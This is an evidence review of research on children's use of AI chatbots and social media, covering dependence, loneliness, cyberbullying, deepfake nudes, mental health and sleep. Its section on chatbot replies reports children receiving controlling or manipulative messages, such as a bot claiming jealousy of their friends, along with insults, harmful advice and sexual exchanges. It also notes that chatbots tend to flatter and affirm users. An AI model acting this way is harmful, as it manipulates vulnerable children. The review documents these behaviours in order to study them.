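Common Sense Media asked children who used AI how hard it would be to give it up for a month. 4% said very hard, 16% said somewhat hard, and 48% said not hard at all. Of all the children surveyed, including those who didn't use AI, about 17% expected it to be hard, including 3% who expected it to be very hard. Among daily users, 42% expected difficulty, compared with 18% of weekly users and about 5% of those who used AI less often.

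The question does not measure compulsive use, so the 42% should not be read as a rate of addiction. A child might find a month without AI hard because it is useful, as an accountant would find a month without spreadsheets hard. Among children who used AI for homework, 16% had trouble starting or finishing it without AI, rising to 28% among those who used it for homework daily. That may be a problem for their learning, but it is different from being unable to stop talking to a companion. The higher rate among daily users also does not show that use creates the difficulty, because people use most often the things they would least like to give up.

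Children also report enjoying AI less than one might expect if it were a compulsive entertainment. In the later survey, 11% of teenagers and 15% of 9-to-12-year-olds who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot", and the Youth AI Safety Institute found a wider gap between use and enjoyment for AI than for any other screen medium. When asked which one platform they could not live without, 4% of children named ChatGPT, whereas 32% of teenagers and 66% of the younger children named YouTube. Low enjoyment does not rule out compulsion, since people can feel driven to do things they no longer like. A small group of children attached to companions would also barely affect these percentages.

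Surveys about social media use different questions. Pew Research Center's *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026) reports that 28% of teenage TikTok users thought they spent too much time on the app. Common Sense Media cites an earlier study in which more than two thirds of 11-to-17-year-olds found it difficult to stop using technology once they had started, or used it to escape negative feelings. Thinking that one spends too much time on an app, struggling to end a session and dreading a month without a tool are separate experiences. The surveys cannot show which technology is harder to stop using until researchers ask the same children the same question about both.

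### Loneliness by frequency of use

Children who use AI more often are more likely to be lonely. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of children who used AI less often or never. Most of the difference is between the children who used AI least and everyone else. If each extra hour with AI added to loneliness, we might expect a wider gap between monthly and daily users, but the survey recorded how often children used AI, not for how long.

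The survey partly supports the theory of compensatory use. Among AI users, 45% of children who often or sometimes felt lonely had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who felt lonely less often. But 56% of children who struggled to concentrate on schoolwork used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other children. Some of the loneliness among frequent users may therefore come from difficulties at school that also lead them to AI. Age could also contribute, because teenagers are more likely than younger children to use AI daily.

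Gallup also found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend, but its researchers could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. About 93% of the young people in their survey had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must have had a human friend too. Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. OPB reports that the JED Foundation's survey found a related association between using AI when distressed and poorer mental health.

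### What counts as cyberbullying, and how common it is

Researchers usually define cyberbullying by adapting the definition of bullying at school. In *Cyberbullying* (2008), Smith and colleagues described it as an aggressive, intentional act that a group or individual carries out repeatedly, through electronic contact, against a victim who cannot easily defend themselves. The requirement of repetition is hard to apply online, because a boy may post a humiliating picture once but his victim suffers it again each time another pupil shares it. Many surveys drop the requirements of repetition and unequal power and ask only about unpleasant incidents.

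Pew's latest survey takes this simpler approach, asking teenagers whether anyone on a platform had called them an offensive name, spread a rumour about them or physically threatened them. Roughly three in ten Snapchat users had experienced at least one of these there, compared with about one in five users of Instagram or TikTok. About three quarters of each platform's users considered harassment and bullying a problem for people their age, many more than had experienced it. When Pew asked in 2022 about six kinds of behaviour, including unwanted explicit images, 46% of American teenagers had experienced at least one. The longer list alone would raise the total, so the two results do not show that cyberbullying has declined.

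*A focus on adolescent peer violence and bullying in Europe, central Asia and Canada* (Cosma, Molcho and Pickett, 2024) reports 2021–22 results from the Health Behaviour in School-aged Children study, which asked the same questions of about 279,000 pupils aged 11, 13 and 15 in 44 countries and regions. About 15% of boys and 16% of girls had recently experienced cyberbullying, up from 12% and 13% four years earlier. About one in eight pupils admitted cyberbullying others. Because the questions stayed similar, the rise is more informative than a difference between two separate polls, though the pandemic had also moved much of children's social life online in the meantime.

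### Overlap with bullying offline, and links with depression and self-harm

Most victims of cyberbullying are also bullied face to face. Przybylski and Bowes (2017), in *Cyberbullying and adolescent well-being in England*, analysed answers from 120,115 15-year-olds. About 27% regularly experienced only offline bullying, 3% experienced both kinds, and fewer than 1% experienced only cyberbullying. Offline bullying also accounted for much more of the variation in wellbeing than cyberbullying did. The data are about a decade old, and children now spend more of their social lives on phones. Still, the result suggests that many victims would continue to be bullied in person if an app were removed.

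Cyberbullying is more strongly linked with mental health than time spent on social media is. *Bullying in the Digital Age* (Kowalski et al., 2014) pooled 131 studies and found a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.3 between being cyberbullied and depression. *Self-Harm, Suicidal Behaviours, and Cyberbullying in Children and Young People* (John et al., 2018) found that victims had 2.35 times the odds of self-harm. If 10% of other children harm themselves, that odds ratio implies that about 21% of victims do. Cyberbullying may not have caused all the extra cases, because most of the studies measured cyberbullying and self-harm at the same time and many victims were also suffering offline.

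*Longitudinal Associations Between Cybervictimization and Mental Health Among U.S. Adolescents* (Rose and Tynes, 2015) found that being cyberbullied predicted later depression and that depression predicted later cyberbullying, which suggests that each can lead to the other. A withdrawn child may be an easier target. Viner and colleagues (2019) followed English teenagers from age 13 to 16 and studied the link between very frequent social media use and psychological distress. Cyberbullying, lost sleep and reduced physical activity together accounted for nearly 60% of the link in girls but only about 12% in boys. For girls at least, these three factors seem to have mattered more than the time spent on social media. If so, spending the same amount of time in private chats with a bot would not necessarily carry the same risk.

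### Insulting, controlling and sexual replies

Some children report chatbot replies that would be cruel or manipulative if a person had sent them, even though a private chat with a chatbot involves no bully in the usual sense. Herbert and colleagues asked about several kinds of such replies, and 20% of the 1,539 Australian children who had used a chatbot said they had experienced at least one.

Attempts at control were the most common, at 13%. They included a chatbot trying to keep the child talking when the child wanted to stop (8%), suggesting that only it understood them (5%) and suggesting that they would not be all right without it (4%). About 3% said a chatbot had claimed to be jealous of their friends or family. The 8% figure may include innocuous behaviour, because assistants often end an answer by offering to do more, and an 11-year-old might reasonably regard that as an attempt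 to keep them talking. An expression of jealousy is harder to interpret as innocuous, and it resembles the simulated hurt that De Freitas describes in companion apps.

Personal insults were less common. About 6% of users, or about 5% of all the children surveyed, reported bullying or hateful treatment, including name-calling (4%) and requests that made them feel uncomfortable or unsafe (3%). Another 6% of users had received harmful advice, and 9% had seen a chatbot make hateful remarks about a group of people. Among teenagers who used chatbots, 7% had received nude or sexual images or had a sexual exchange. Herbert and colleagues did not ask whether the teenagers had requested this material, so the figure does not separate unwelcome approaches from material they sought out of curiosity. They also asked only whether each thing had ever happened, so one bad reply counts the same as months of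 them.

Sexually diverse teenagers were more likely than their heterosexual peers to report these experiences (31% against 16%). They also used companions more and had more romantic conversations with them, so the difference may reflect the products they chose and the subjects they raised. The rates were similar across age groups. They were also similar for children with and without a disability, which is somewhat surprising because children with a disability used companions more.

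A smaller American result is consistent with this. Common Sense Media found that 17% of children who used chatbots had seen one say or show something that they felt "wasn't OK" or was not meant for someone their age. Only a third of them told a trusted adult about the most recent occasion. Australian children seemed more willing to talk. Among those who had felt something negative because of a chatbot, 63% had told a real person at least some of the time. But the most common negative feeling was confusion, and children are probably more willing to mention a confusing answer than a sexual message.

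These reports show that a noticeable minority of children receive hostile and controlling replies from chatbots, but not how much the replies hurt them. A chatbot's insults may hurt less than cyberbullying because no classmate sees them, except perhaps when the child regards the chatbot as a close friend. Researchers have studied the effects of cyberbullying for years, but surveys of chatbot users have only begun to count the incidents.

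### AI-made sexual images of classmates

AI is more directly connected with cyberbullying when one child uses it against another. Nudify apps turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image, and using them takes little skill. Editing pictures with AI is already familiar, and about half of the chatbot users in the eSafety survey had edited an image with a chatbot. A fake nude that pupils pass around a school has all the elements of cyberbullying: intention, a victim who cannot easily respond, an audience, and harm that recurs whenever someone shares the image.

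Thorn, a US child protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in eight knew someone who had been the subject of a deepfake nude, and about one in 17 had been a victim. UNICEF reported in February 2026 that images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been turned into sexual fakes within the previous year. In some of those countries, one child in 25 was affected. The UNICEF figures include fakes made by strangers and adults as well as by other pupils, so they do not measure abuse among classmates alone.

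*In Deep Trouble* (2024), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, found that about 15% of high school students had heard of a sexual or intimate fake depicting someone connected with their school during the 2023–24 school year. The share who were victims could be much smaller, because everyone in a school of 1,000 pupils could hear about a single image. Awareness also matters in itself, because a girl who knows that it happened to someone in her year may stop posting photographs of herself.

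About 2% of the young people in Thorn's survey admitted making a fake nude, fewer than said they had been victims. Some makers presumably did not admit it, and one pupil with a nudify app and a class photograph can target many others. Social media supplies the photographs and the audience for this kind of abuse, so it is not only a harm of AI.

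## Compulsive use and mental health: associations and change over time

Common Sense Media and Gallup both found more loneliness among young people who turned to AI more, but neither could tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. Social media researchers have faced the same problem for over a decade, with better data, including surveys of several hundred thousand teenagers and cohorts followed for years. They still disagree about how large the associations are and whether hours of use are the right measure.

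### Small correlations and steep trends

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that smartphones and social media caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s. Their fellow psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski and Christopher Ferguson think the evidence is too weak to support this. The two sides have reached opposite conclusions from some of the same surveys.

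*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed survey data on 355,358 British and American teenagers. It repeated the analysis under thousands of combinations of the choices researchers have to make with such data: which questions measure wellbeing, which measure technology use and what to adjust for. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Eating potatoes was almost as strongly associated with lower wellbeing, and being bullied was about four times as strongly associated with it.

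Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) replied in *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health, especially among girls* that the average combined social media with television and gaming, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at about 0.2. At that strength, about 56 of every 100 girls in the heavier-using half would be in the half with poorer mental health, compared with 44 in the lighter-using half. Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) reports from British data that girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about three times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent none. A modest correlation and a threefold difference can come from the same data, because comparing the extremes leaves out the many girls in between.

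Haidt and Twenge's case also rests on timing. In the US government's annual survey of drug use and health, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. *Worldwide increases in adolescent loneliness* (Twenge, Haidt and colleagues, 2021) reported that loneliness at school rose in 36 of 37 countries between 2012 and 2018, as smartphones spread. Haidt also suggests why correlations between individuals might be small. If a whole class moves its social life online, a girl without a phone loses her friends' company too, so comparing her with her classmates will miss the harm.

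That argument is plausible, but it makes surveys of individuals nearly irrelevant, so it needs support from comparisons between whole schools or countries. One such comparison went against it. Vuorre and Przybylski (2023), in *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, found no sign that wellbeing fell as Facebook spread, although their data covered mostly adults and ended in 2019. Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024, argued that the associations researchers do find may arise because troubled teenagers use social media more, or differently. Ferguson goes further and regards correlations below 0.1 as too weak to distinguish from the noise that questionnaires produce. The trend has also turned slightly. The same government survey found that about 20% of American adolescents of both sexes had a depressive episode in 2021 and 18% in 2023,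 with no comparable fall in social media use. (The pandemic may have inflated the earlier figure.)

The sceptics have the stronger case about average hours of use, but Haidt and Twenge are right that the association is stronger in girls than on average. Neither point establishes cause and effect.

### Addictive use and hours of use

Many researchers have since moved from asking how long children spend on social media to asking whether they can stop. Use is compulsive when a person finds it hard to control and continues despite harm. A girl who spends one hour a day on social media and panics when her phone dies may be using it compulsively, while a boy who spends three hours a day editing skateboarding videos may not be.

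The best evidence for this distinction comes from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which follows almost 12,000 American children born between 2005 and 2009. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths* (Xiao et al., 2025) grouped 4,285 of them by how their answers to questions about addictive use changed over several years. Nearly a third showed increasing addictive use of social media or mobile phones from about age 11. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This is your teen's brain on phones and social media*, the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour was two to three times as high in children whose addictive use increased as in those whose use stayed low. Total hours of use did not predict the risk.

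The comparison between hours and addictive use was not quite fair. Xiao and colleagues measured total screen time only at the start of the study, when the children were about 10 and few used much social media, but they tracked addictive use into the early teens. Any measure taken at age 10 would probably predict less about a 14-year-old than one that continued into the early teens. The trajectories also overlapped in time with the suicidal thoughts, so some children may have become distressed first and used their phones compulsively afterwards. The study shows that clinicians can learn more by asking about control over use than about hours, but not that making an app less compelling would prevent suicides.

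The associations also differed by activity. High video game use was associated mainly with anxiety and depression, and high social media use mainly with rule-breaking and aggression. This pattern does not fit easily with theories that social media harms children chiefly by making them feel inferior.

*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata and colleagues, 2025) used the ABCD data to track changes within each child. Over three years, average social media use rose from about 7 minutes a day to 73. When children used social media more than their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, with standardised effects of 0.07 and 0.09 in the two later intervals. Depressive symptoms did not predict a later rise in use. This is some of the strongest observational evidence that increased use comes before depressive symptoms. But the effects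 are small, and a family breakdown or a move to a harsher school could still have caused both the increased use and the symptoms.

Researchers reported more ABCD results in December 2025. Nagata's group found that children whose social media use was rising did slightly worse on tests of reading, memory and vocabulary than children who used little or none, even at about an hour a day. In a separate analysis, the neuroscientist Torkel Klingberg and colleagues found that social media use, unlike gaming or watching shows, predicted more symptoms of inattention. These analyses used the same cohort of children, so they don't independently confirm each other, although The Philadelphia Inquirer took such findings as a sign that research was finally converging. If the families who stayed in the ABCD study are unusual, or its questions about screens are poor, every paper based on it will have the same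 flaw.

### Pupils who turn to chatbots with their troubles

The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* describes an anonymous survey by Kamilla Bonnesen, Tracy Vaillancourt and colleagues of 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12, aged roughly 9 to 18, across four school boards in Ontario, Canada. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships. By the researchers' criteria, 57.7% of these pupils had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the rest. The pupils who had used chatbots this way were also lonelier and felt they mattered less to other people.

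The first group's rate of emotional problems is therefore about twice the second's. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, sense of mattering and use of AI for schoolwork, it was only 26% higher, so most of the gap overlaps with other differences between the groups. The smaller figure is fairer if loneliness led pupils to chatbots, but if talking to chatbots made pupils lonelier, the adjustment removed part of the harm the researchers were looking for. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right.

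Chatbot use would also be a poor test for distress, because roughly two thirds of the pupils with serious emotional problems had not used a chatbot for emotional support. Bonnesen and Vaillancourt suggest that adults who learn of such use should treat it as an opening for a conversation, which seems sensible.

The Jed Foundation (2026) also asked about mental health in its survey of American pupils, which ran from October 2025 to April 2026. Nearly three in five had used AI when sad, stressed or lonely, almost a third had asked it for advice about relationships or solving problems, and more than one in ten had talked to it for companionship. Pupils who used it in any of these ways tended to be lonelier and have poorer mental health. They were also more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour, though some of those thoughts may predate their first use of a chatbot. The pupils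 all came from 21 schools and districts enrolled in the charity's mental health programmes, so they may differ from American pupils in general.

Two surveys by the research organisation RAND and its partners show how quickly the use of AI for mental health advice has spread among young people. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13.1% of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, surveyed in February and March 2025, had sought advice or help from AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% of another 1,009, surveyed in November 2025, had used a chatbot for mental health advice.

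The share of young people who had ever sought such advice grew by nearly half in about nine months. The rise is probably too large to be due to chance, but it consisted almost entirely of people who sought advice less than once a month. The share of all the young people who sought it at least monthly hardly changed, from 8.6% in the first survey to 8.2% in the second. Among those who sought advice, the share who did so at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%.

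About nine in ten users in both surveys found the advice at least somewhat helpful. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that the researchers cautioned that these ratings may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to affirm what users tell them. In the second survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody that they sought this advice, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult.

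It is unclear whether chatbots stand in for human help. In the second RAND survey, young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of having also consulted a chatbot. But The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* describes a survey of over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 with a different pattern. Those whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health. Both results would make sense if distress leads young people to try whatever help is available, which includes a doctor for some but only a chatbot for others.

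The purpose of use matters more than the amount, as in the loneliness surveys. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a study of Chinese college students in which depression was associated with using chatbots for companionship but not for learning. In a study of young adults, those who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious than others, while those who used it to learn and explore were less so. The review also cites a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. None of these studies followed participants over time.

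### Which comes first

The largest study to follow adolescents' use of AI over time suggests that distress comes before dependence on AI. For *AI Technology panic* (2024), Huang, Lai and colleagues gave paper questionnaires to Chinese pupils in the spring and autumn of 2022. They analysed answers from the 3,843 pupils who responded both times, whose average age was 13. They measured depression and anxiety with standard medical questionnaires, and dependence on AI with five statements such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence".

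The study used a cross-lagged model, which predicts each autumn score from the spring scores on both measures. Pupils who were one standard deviation more depressed in spring scored 0.104 standard deviations higher on dependence in autumn than their spring dependence would predict. For anxiety, the figure was 0.078. The estimates for the effect of spring dependence on autumn depression and anxiety were both 0.018, too small to distinguish from zero.

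Huang and colleagues also asked why the pupils used AI. Depressed pupils were later more likely to use it to escape their problems or avoid being alone, and pupils with those motives later became more dependent. Using AI for entertainment or information did not have this effect. This is the pattern expected from compensatory use, but the motives explain little of the link between depression and later dependence. The estimated effect of depression on dependence through escape is 0.008, less than a tenth of the overall effect.

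This study did not find harm, and the margin of error around its estimate of 0.018 extends to roughly 0.045. An average effect as large as the 0.07 to 0.09 that Nagata and colleagues found for social media therefore seems unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models. Nagata and colleagues could also separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people, which Huang and colleagues could not do with only two rounds of questions.

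A bigger difficulty is that the study covers older technology. In 2022, "AI" mostly meant voice assistants such as Siri and Xiaoai. The definition for pupils printed in the paper names ChatGPT and its Chinese rival ERNIE Bot, but neither existed in spring 2022, so at least some pupils must have answered about something else. Huang and colleagues concluded that "excessive panic" about AI dependence was unnecessary. That was reasonable for the products of 2022, but their study is much weaker evidence about companions that remember a child's secrets and send messages first.

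A study by the psychologist Anne Maheux and colleagues at the University of North Carolina may provide more relevant evidence. It covers middle-school pupils, aged about 11 to 14, in one American state. OPB reported that the study was still unpublished at the end of October 2026, when Maheux discussed it with a reporter. She said that preliminary data from researchers suggested influence in both directions, with children in poorer mental health seeking out AI and perhaps becoming worse as a result. Until the paper appears, other researchers cannot check how strong the influence is in each direction or how well the team ruled out other causes.

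Among adults, the link between chatbot use and loneliness depends on how researchers measure loneliness. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 people in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

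The two results need not conflict. A single question may capture a passing feeling that a few weeks of chatbot conversations could change, while a sense of belonging built up over years moves slowly, leaving little change to predict. Answers to a single question also depend more on chance and on mood that day. Folk and Dunn described their analyses as exploratory and urged caution, and PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* notes that all the data were self-reported. If the single-item result is right, it would be an early sign that compensatory use can make the original problem worse. It is unknown whether the result would hold for 13-year-olds, whose friendships change much faster than adults' do.

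### Scales borrowed from smartphones and fast food

These findings depend on how researchers define dependence, and many took their definitions from research on other subjects. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Huang and colleagues adapted their five statements from smartphone addiction scales. Other researchers replaced "social media" with "AI" in social media addiction scales, or drew on computer addiction scales. One team took seven items from a fast food addiction scale.

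Borrowing saves time and could allow direct comparisons between technologies, but it assumes that problems with AI use have the same structure as problems with phone use. According to Dagnino and colleagues, the studies concern at least three different problems: compulsive use, handing over too much thinking to AI, and emotional attachment. Questionnaires often mix these in a single score. One includes difficulty in stopping ChatGPT use, the statement that ChatGPT is "like an intimate friend", and a preference for using it to find information. The last may only mean that the user finds it helpful.

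*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reproduces an 11-item scale that doctors might use with adolescents. Several items, such as having trouble completing work without AI, fit a pupil who relies on it for schoolwork. None covers losing sleep, neglecting friends or feeling responsible for a companion. A pupil who drafts every essay with ChatGPT could therefore easily score higher than one who spends evenings confiding in Replika.

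| What a pupil agrees with | If use is compulsive | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling anxious without AI | Withdrawal | A deadline is close and AI is the usual help |
| Trouble finishing work without AI | Loss of control | Weak skills, or a task set with AI in mind |
| Preferring ChatGPT for information | Preoccupation | It is quicker than searching |
| ChatGPT is like a close friend | Attachment that is hard to break | Enjoyment, with no trouble stopping |

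The cut-off can affect estimates of dependence as much as the questions do. Huang and colleagues asked pupils to rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree) and counted anyone who averaged above 2 as dependent. A pupil who chose 2 for four statements and 3 for the fifth would average 2.2 and qualify. By this measure, 17% of pupils were dependent on AI in spring 2022 and 24% in the autumn. It is hard to believe that one in six Chinese pupils was clinically dependent on AI before ChatGPT existed. The rise is more informative than either figure because the same pupils answered the same questions both times.

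These problems can distort associations with mental health in either direction. Dagnino and colleagues describe a dependence scale whose items overlap with a measure of anxiety about AI, which the same study treated as a separate variable. Questionnaires with nearly the same questions will correlate whatever effect the technology has. Elsewhere, scales that count engaged students as dependent probably hide harm. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times. Those who scored higher on dependence were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which in turn predicted slightly less anxiety later. The researchers suggested that their scale had picked up some students who were simply more engaged with their work, and did not conclude that dependence protects students. *Pathways linking AI dependence to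 psychological distress* also measures dependence by students' reliance on AI in their studies, so parents can learn little about companions from its results.

### Compensatory use and harm in both directions

There is stronger evidence that distress leads young people to chatbots than that chatbots cause distress. The evidence that distress comes first is from Huang and colleagues' pupils, Folk and Dunn's broader measure, and young people's own explanations. In the Jed Foundation's survey of people aged 13 to 24, 12% had used AI for their mental health, and 65% of those said they did so because they had nobody they trusted. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* reports that adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were more dependent on AI. Although the adolescents were surveyed only once, chatbot use is unlikely to cause abuse,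 so the association probably runs mostly from abuse to dependence.

Other evidence cited for compensatory use is less decisive. Poor mental health is associated with using chatbots for company but not with using them for algebra, as the theory predicts. But the same pattern would appear if long personal conversations with a chatbot harmed mental health while help with algebra did not.

Compensatory use also does not rule out harm. A teenager may start drinking because of anxiety and end up with a drinking problem as well. On the numbers so far, the similar spiral that many people fear with chatbots, in which distress increases use and use increases distress, is unlikely to be typical. If each standard deviation of distress raises dependence by 0.1 standard deviations, as in Huang and colleagues' study, and each standard deviation of dependence raises distress by 0.05, slightly more than their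 margin of error allows, one full turn of the loop would add only 0.005 standard deviations of distress. The next turn would add almost nothing. If spirals occur, they must be concentrated in a minority of children whom chatbots affect much more than average.

Such a minority would be easy to miss because children's use varies widely. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux and colleagues (2026) analysed what 3,363 young Americans typed into AI apps on devices their parents monitored with Aura software. These records don't rely on questionnaires, in which people often misremember their digital habits and tend to leave out embarrassing ones. The median user opened an AI app on 4 days, but one user did so on 247. The researchers counted each day that a child used a particular app as one unit. Of these units, 62% involved using AI as a tool, 15% involved sexual role-play and 15% involved violence,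 with some falling into more than one category. Children typed the most words on days involving violence, followed by sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support.

Children whose parents pay for monitoring software are not typical, and the records contain only the child's side of the conversation. The median was 6 messages per day on a given app, and the highest count was 2,865. The researchers did not measure mental health, and the child who sent the most messages might have been desperate or absorbed in an elaborate game.

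## Sleep: diaries, phone logs and trackers

Lost sleep may partly explain why heavy social media use is linked to distress, as Viner and colleagues' results for English girls suggested. Sleep is easier to check than mood because a wrist device can estimate it without relying on the child's account. Most researchers have still asked children about their sleep, and the answers often differ from what the devices record.

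### How a phone could shorten the night

A child with a phone may stay up later to use it. A game or a quarrel may leave them too alert to fall asleep, messages may wake them during the night, and light from the screen may delay their body clock, so that they feel sleepy later. Poor sleep can also lead to phone use, since a child who is lying awake may well pick up a phone. *A biopsychosocial approach to sleep health during puberty*, a review, finds support for both directions but more long-term evidence that devices disturb sleep.

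For *Screen Use at Bedtime and Sleep Duration and Quality Among Youths*, Brosnan, Haszard and colleagues (2024) filmed 79 New Zealanders aged 11 to 14 over a total of 323 nights. Each child wore a chest camera for the two hours before bed. After that, an infrared camera in the bedroom recorded any screen use under the covers, and a wrist tracker measured sleep. The researchers compared different nights for the same child.

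Screen time in the two hours before bed had no detectable link with how long children slept. On evenings with screens, they fell asleep about half an hour later than on the few evenings without, but they also woke nearly that much later. In bed, however, every 10 minutes of screen use was associated with 3 minutes less sleep, and every 10 minutes of interactive use, such as gaming or messaging, with 9 minutes less.

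Health bodies in several countries advise teenagers to put screens away an hour or two before bedtime, mostly on the basis of questionnaires. In the filmed homes, whether a child stopped using screens 30, 60 or 120 minutes before trying to sleep made no detectable difference. A questionnaire about "screens before bed" would not have distinguished an hour of television on the sofa from 15 minutes of gaming in bed. But the study was small, and the children knew about the cameras, though 77% said this had not changed their behaviour.

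The results favour the simplest explanation, that screen use in bed takes up time children would otherwise spend asleep. Ten more minutes on a screen in bed delayed when children tried to sleep by about 9 minutes, but once they put the screen down, they fell asleep no more slowly than on other nights. This is evidence against a large effect of arousal. Interactive use reduced sleep more than watching videos did (9 minutes against 4), as the arousal theory predicts, but the margins of error overlap.

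The evidence that light affects sleep is better established for light in general than for light from phones. According to *Patterns, determinants and associated outcomes with adolescent sleep health in Africa*, even moderate evening light, particularly bluish light, delays the body clock, including in adolescents. A week of filming could easily miss a slow shift in the body clock over months, but light does not seem to explain much of the sleep lost on a particular night.

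Evidence on notifications comes mainly from the ABCD study, a large American cohort. *Bedtime screen use behaviors and sleep outcomes* reports that young adolescents who left their ringer on overnight had more trouble falling or staying asleep than those who switched off their phones. The cameras recorded few signs of this trouble. *From dusk to dawn* (Brosnan, Meredith-Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of the filmed children used a screen after first trying to sleep. This happened on 16% of nights, typically for eight minutes and mostly to listen to something.

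Older teenagers may be more restless at night. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Adolescents average 50 minutes of smartphone use during school nights* (2026) describes phone logs from 657 ABCD participants, whose average age was 15. They spent an average of 50 minutes on their phones between 10 pm and 6 am on school nights, including about 33 minutes on social media. During the study, 52% used their phones between midnight and 4 am at least once. The logs cannot show whether the phone woke them or they were already awake.

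The study that filmed children's bedrooms found no clear loss of sleep on nights when they used social media in bed. They fell asleep 38 minutes later on those nights, but they also woke 23 minutes later. The estimate is imprecise because the children averaged only about four minutes of social media use in bed.

A pooled analysis of 25 studies by Bourke and colleagues, covering 4,562 people aged 3 to 25, also found small effects from one night to the next, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Modest effects of daily screen time found on youth sleep* (2026). On days when young people had more screen time than usual, they fell asleep slightly later (a correlation of 0.079) but did not sleep significantly less. They rated their sleep as poorer after using screens past bedtime (−0.092), but almost no poorer after using them earlier in the evening (−0.005). Earlier use may still matter if it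 carries on into the night. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports conference findings that teenagers who used their phones more than usual before bedtime also used them more late at night.

### One night, four lengths

The filmed nights also show how much the definition of sleep matters. The table gives the length of the same night under each definition, calculated from the average clock times that Brosnan and colleagues recorded.

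| What counts as sleep | A likely way to measure it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into bed until waking | A parent's recollection | 9 h 22 min |
| Trying to sleep until waking | A careful diary, or video | 8 h 53 min |
| Falling asleep until waking | A wrist tracker | 8 h 10 min |
| The same, minus time awake in the night | A wrist tracker | 7 h 15 min |

A child who needs nine hours of sleep gets enough according to the first measure, but nearly two hours too little according to the last. Trackers also make errors. They infer sleep from stillness, so they can count a child who is lying still but awake as asleep, and a restless sleeper as awake.

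Recall questionnaires are cheap enough for studies of 10,000 children, but the results depend on who answers. *The longitudinal effects of social media on sleep among youth* (Sullivan, Dubicka and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian study in which frequent social media use predicted shorter sleep when children reported their own hours, but not when their parents reported them. Parents may not know what happens after lights out, and children who feel guilty about their phones may blame them for a bad night. A diary filled in each morning reduces forgetting, but people still have to estimate when they fell asleep.

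Phone logs measure use much better than memory does. In *Longitudinal patterns of digital parenting restrictions and adolescent screen use*, ABCD participants estimated that they used their phones for about 3 hours a day, while the logs averaged 5.3 hours. Only Android owners supplied logs, which may account for part of the gap. Logs are less reliable for measuring sleep. *Understanding sleep and smartphone use in diverse adolescents through passive digital monitoring* (Shahnovsky, Ekstein and colleagues, 2026) treated the first night-time hour with under a minute of phone use as the start of sleep. This rule would count a teenager who put the phone down and watched television until 1 a.m. as asleep while still watching.

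Much of the long-term evidence on social media relies on the weaker methods. Sullivan and colleagues found 12 studies that followed young people over time, and about 70% of them found that social media use predicted later bedtimes, slower sleep onset or other sleep problems. All relied on self-reports of social media use, and almost all on self-reports of sleep. The amount of use may matter more for bedtimes than it seems to for mood. When Dutch researchers entered compulsive use and frequency of use into the same model, only frequency predicted later bedtimes the following year. This makes sense if phones shorten sleep mainly by taking up time, because time spent scrolling can delay sleep whether or not the person enjoys it.

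### Owning a smartphone at 12

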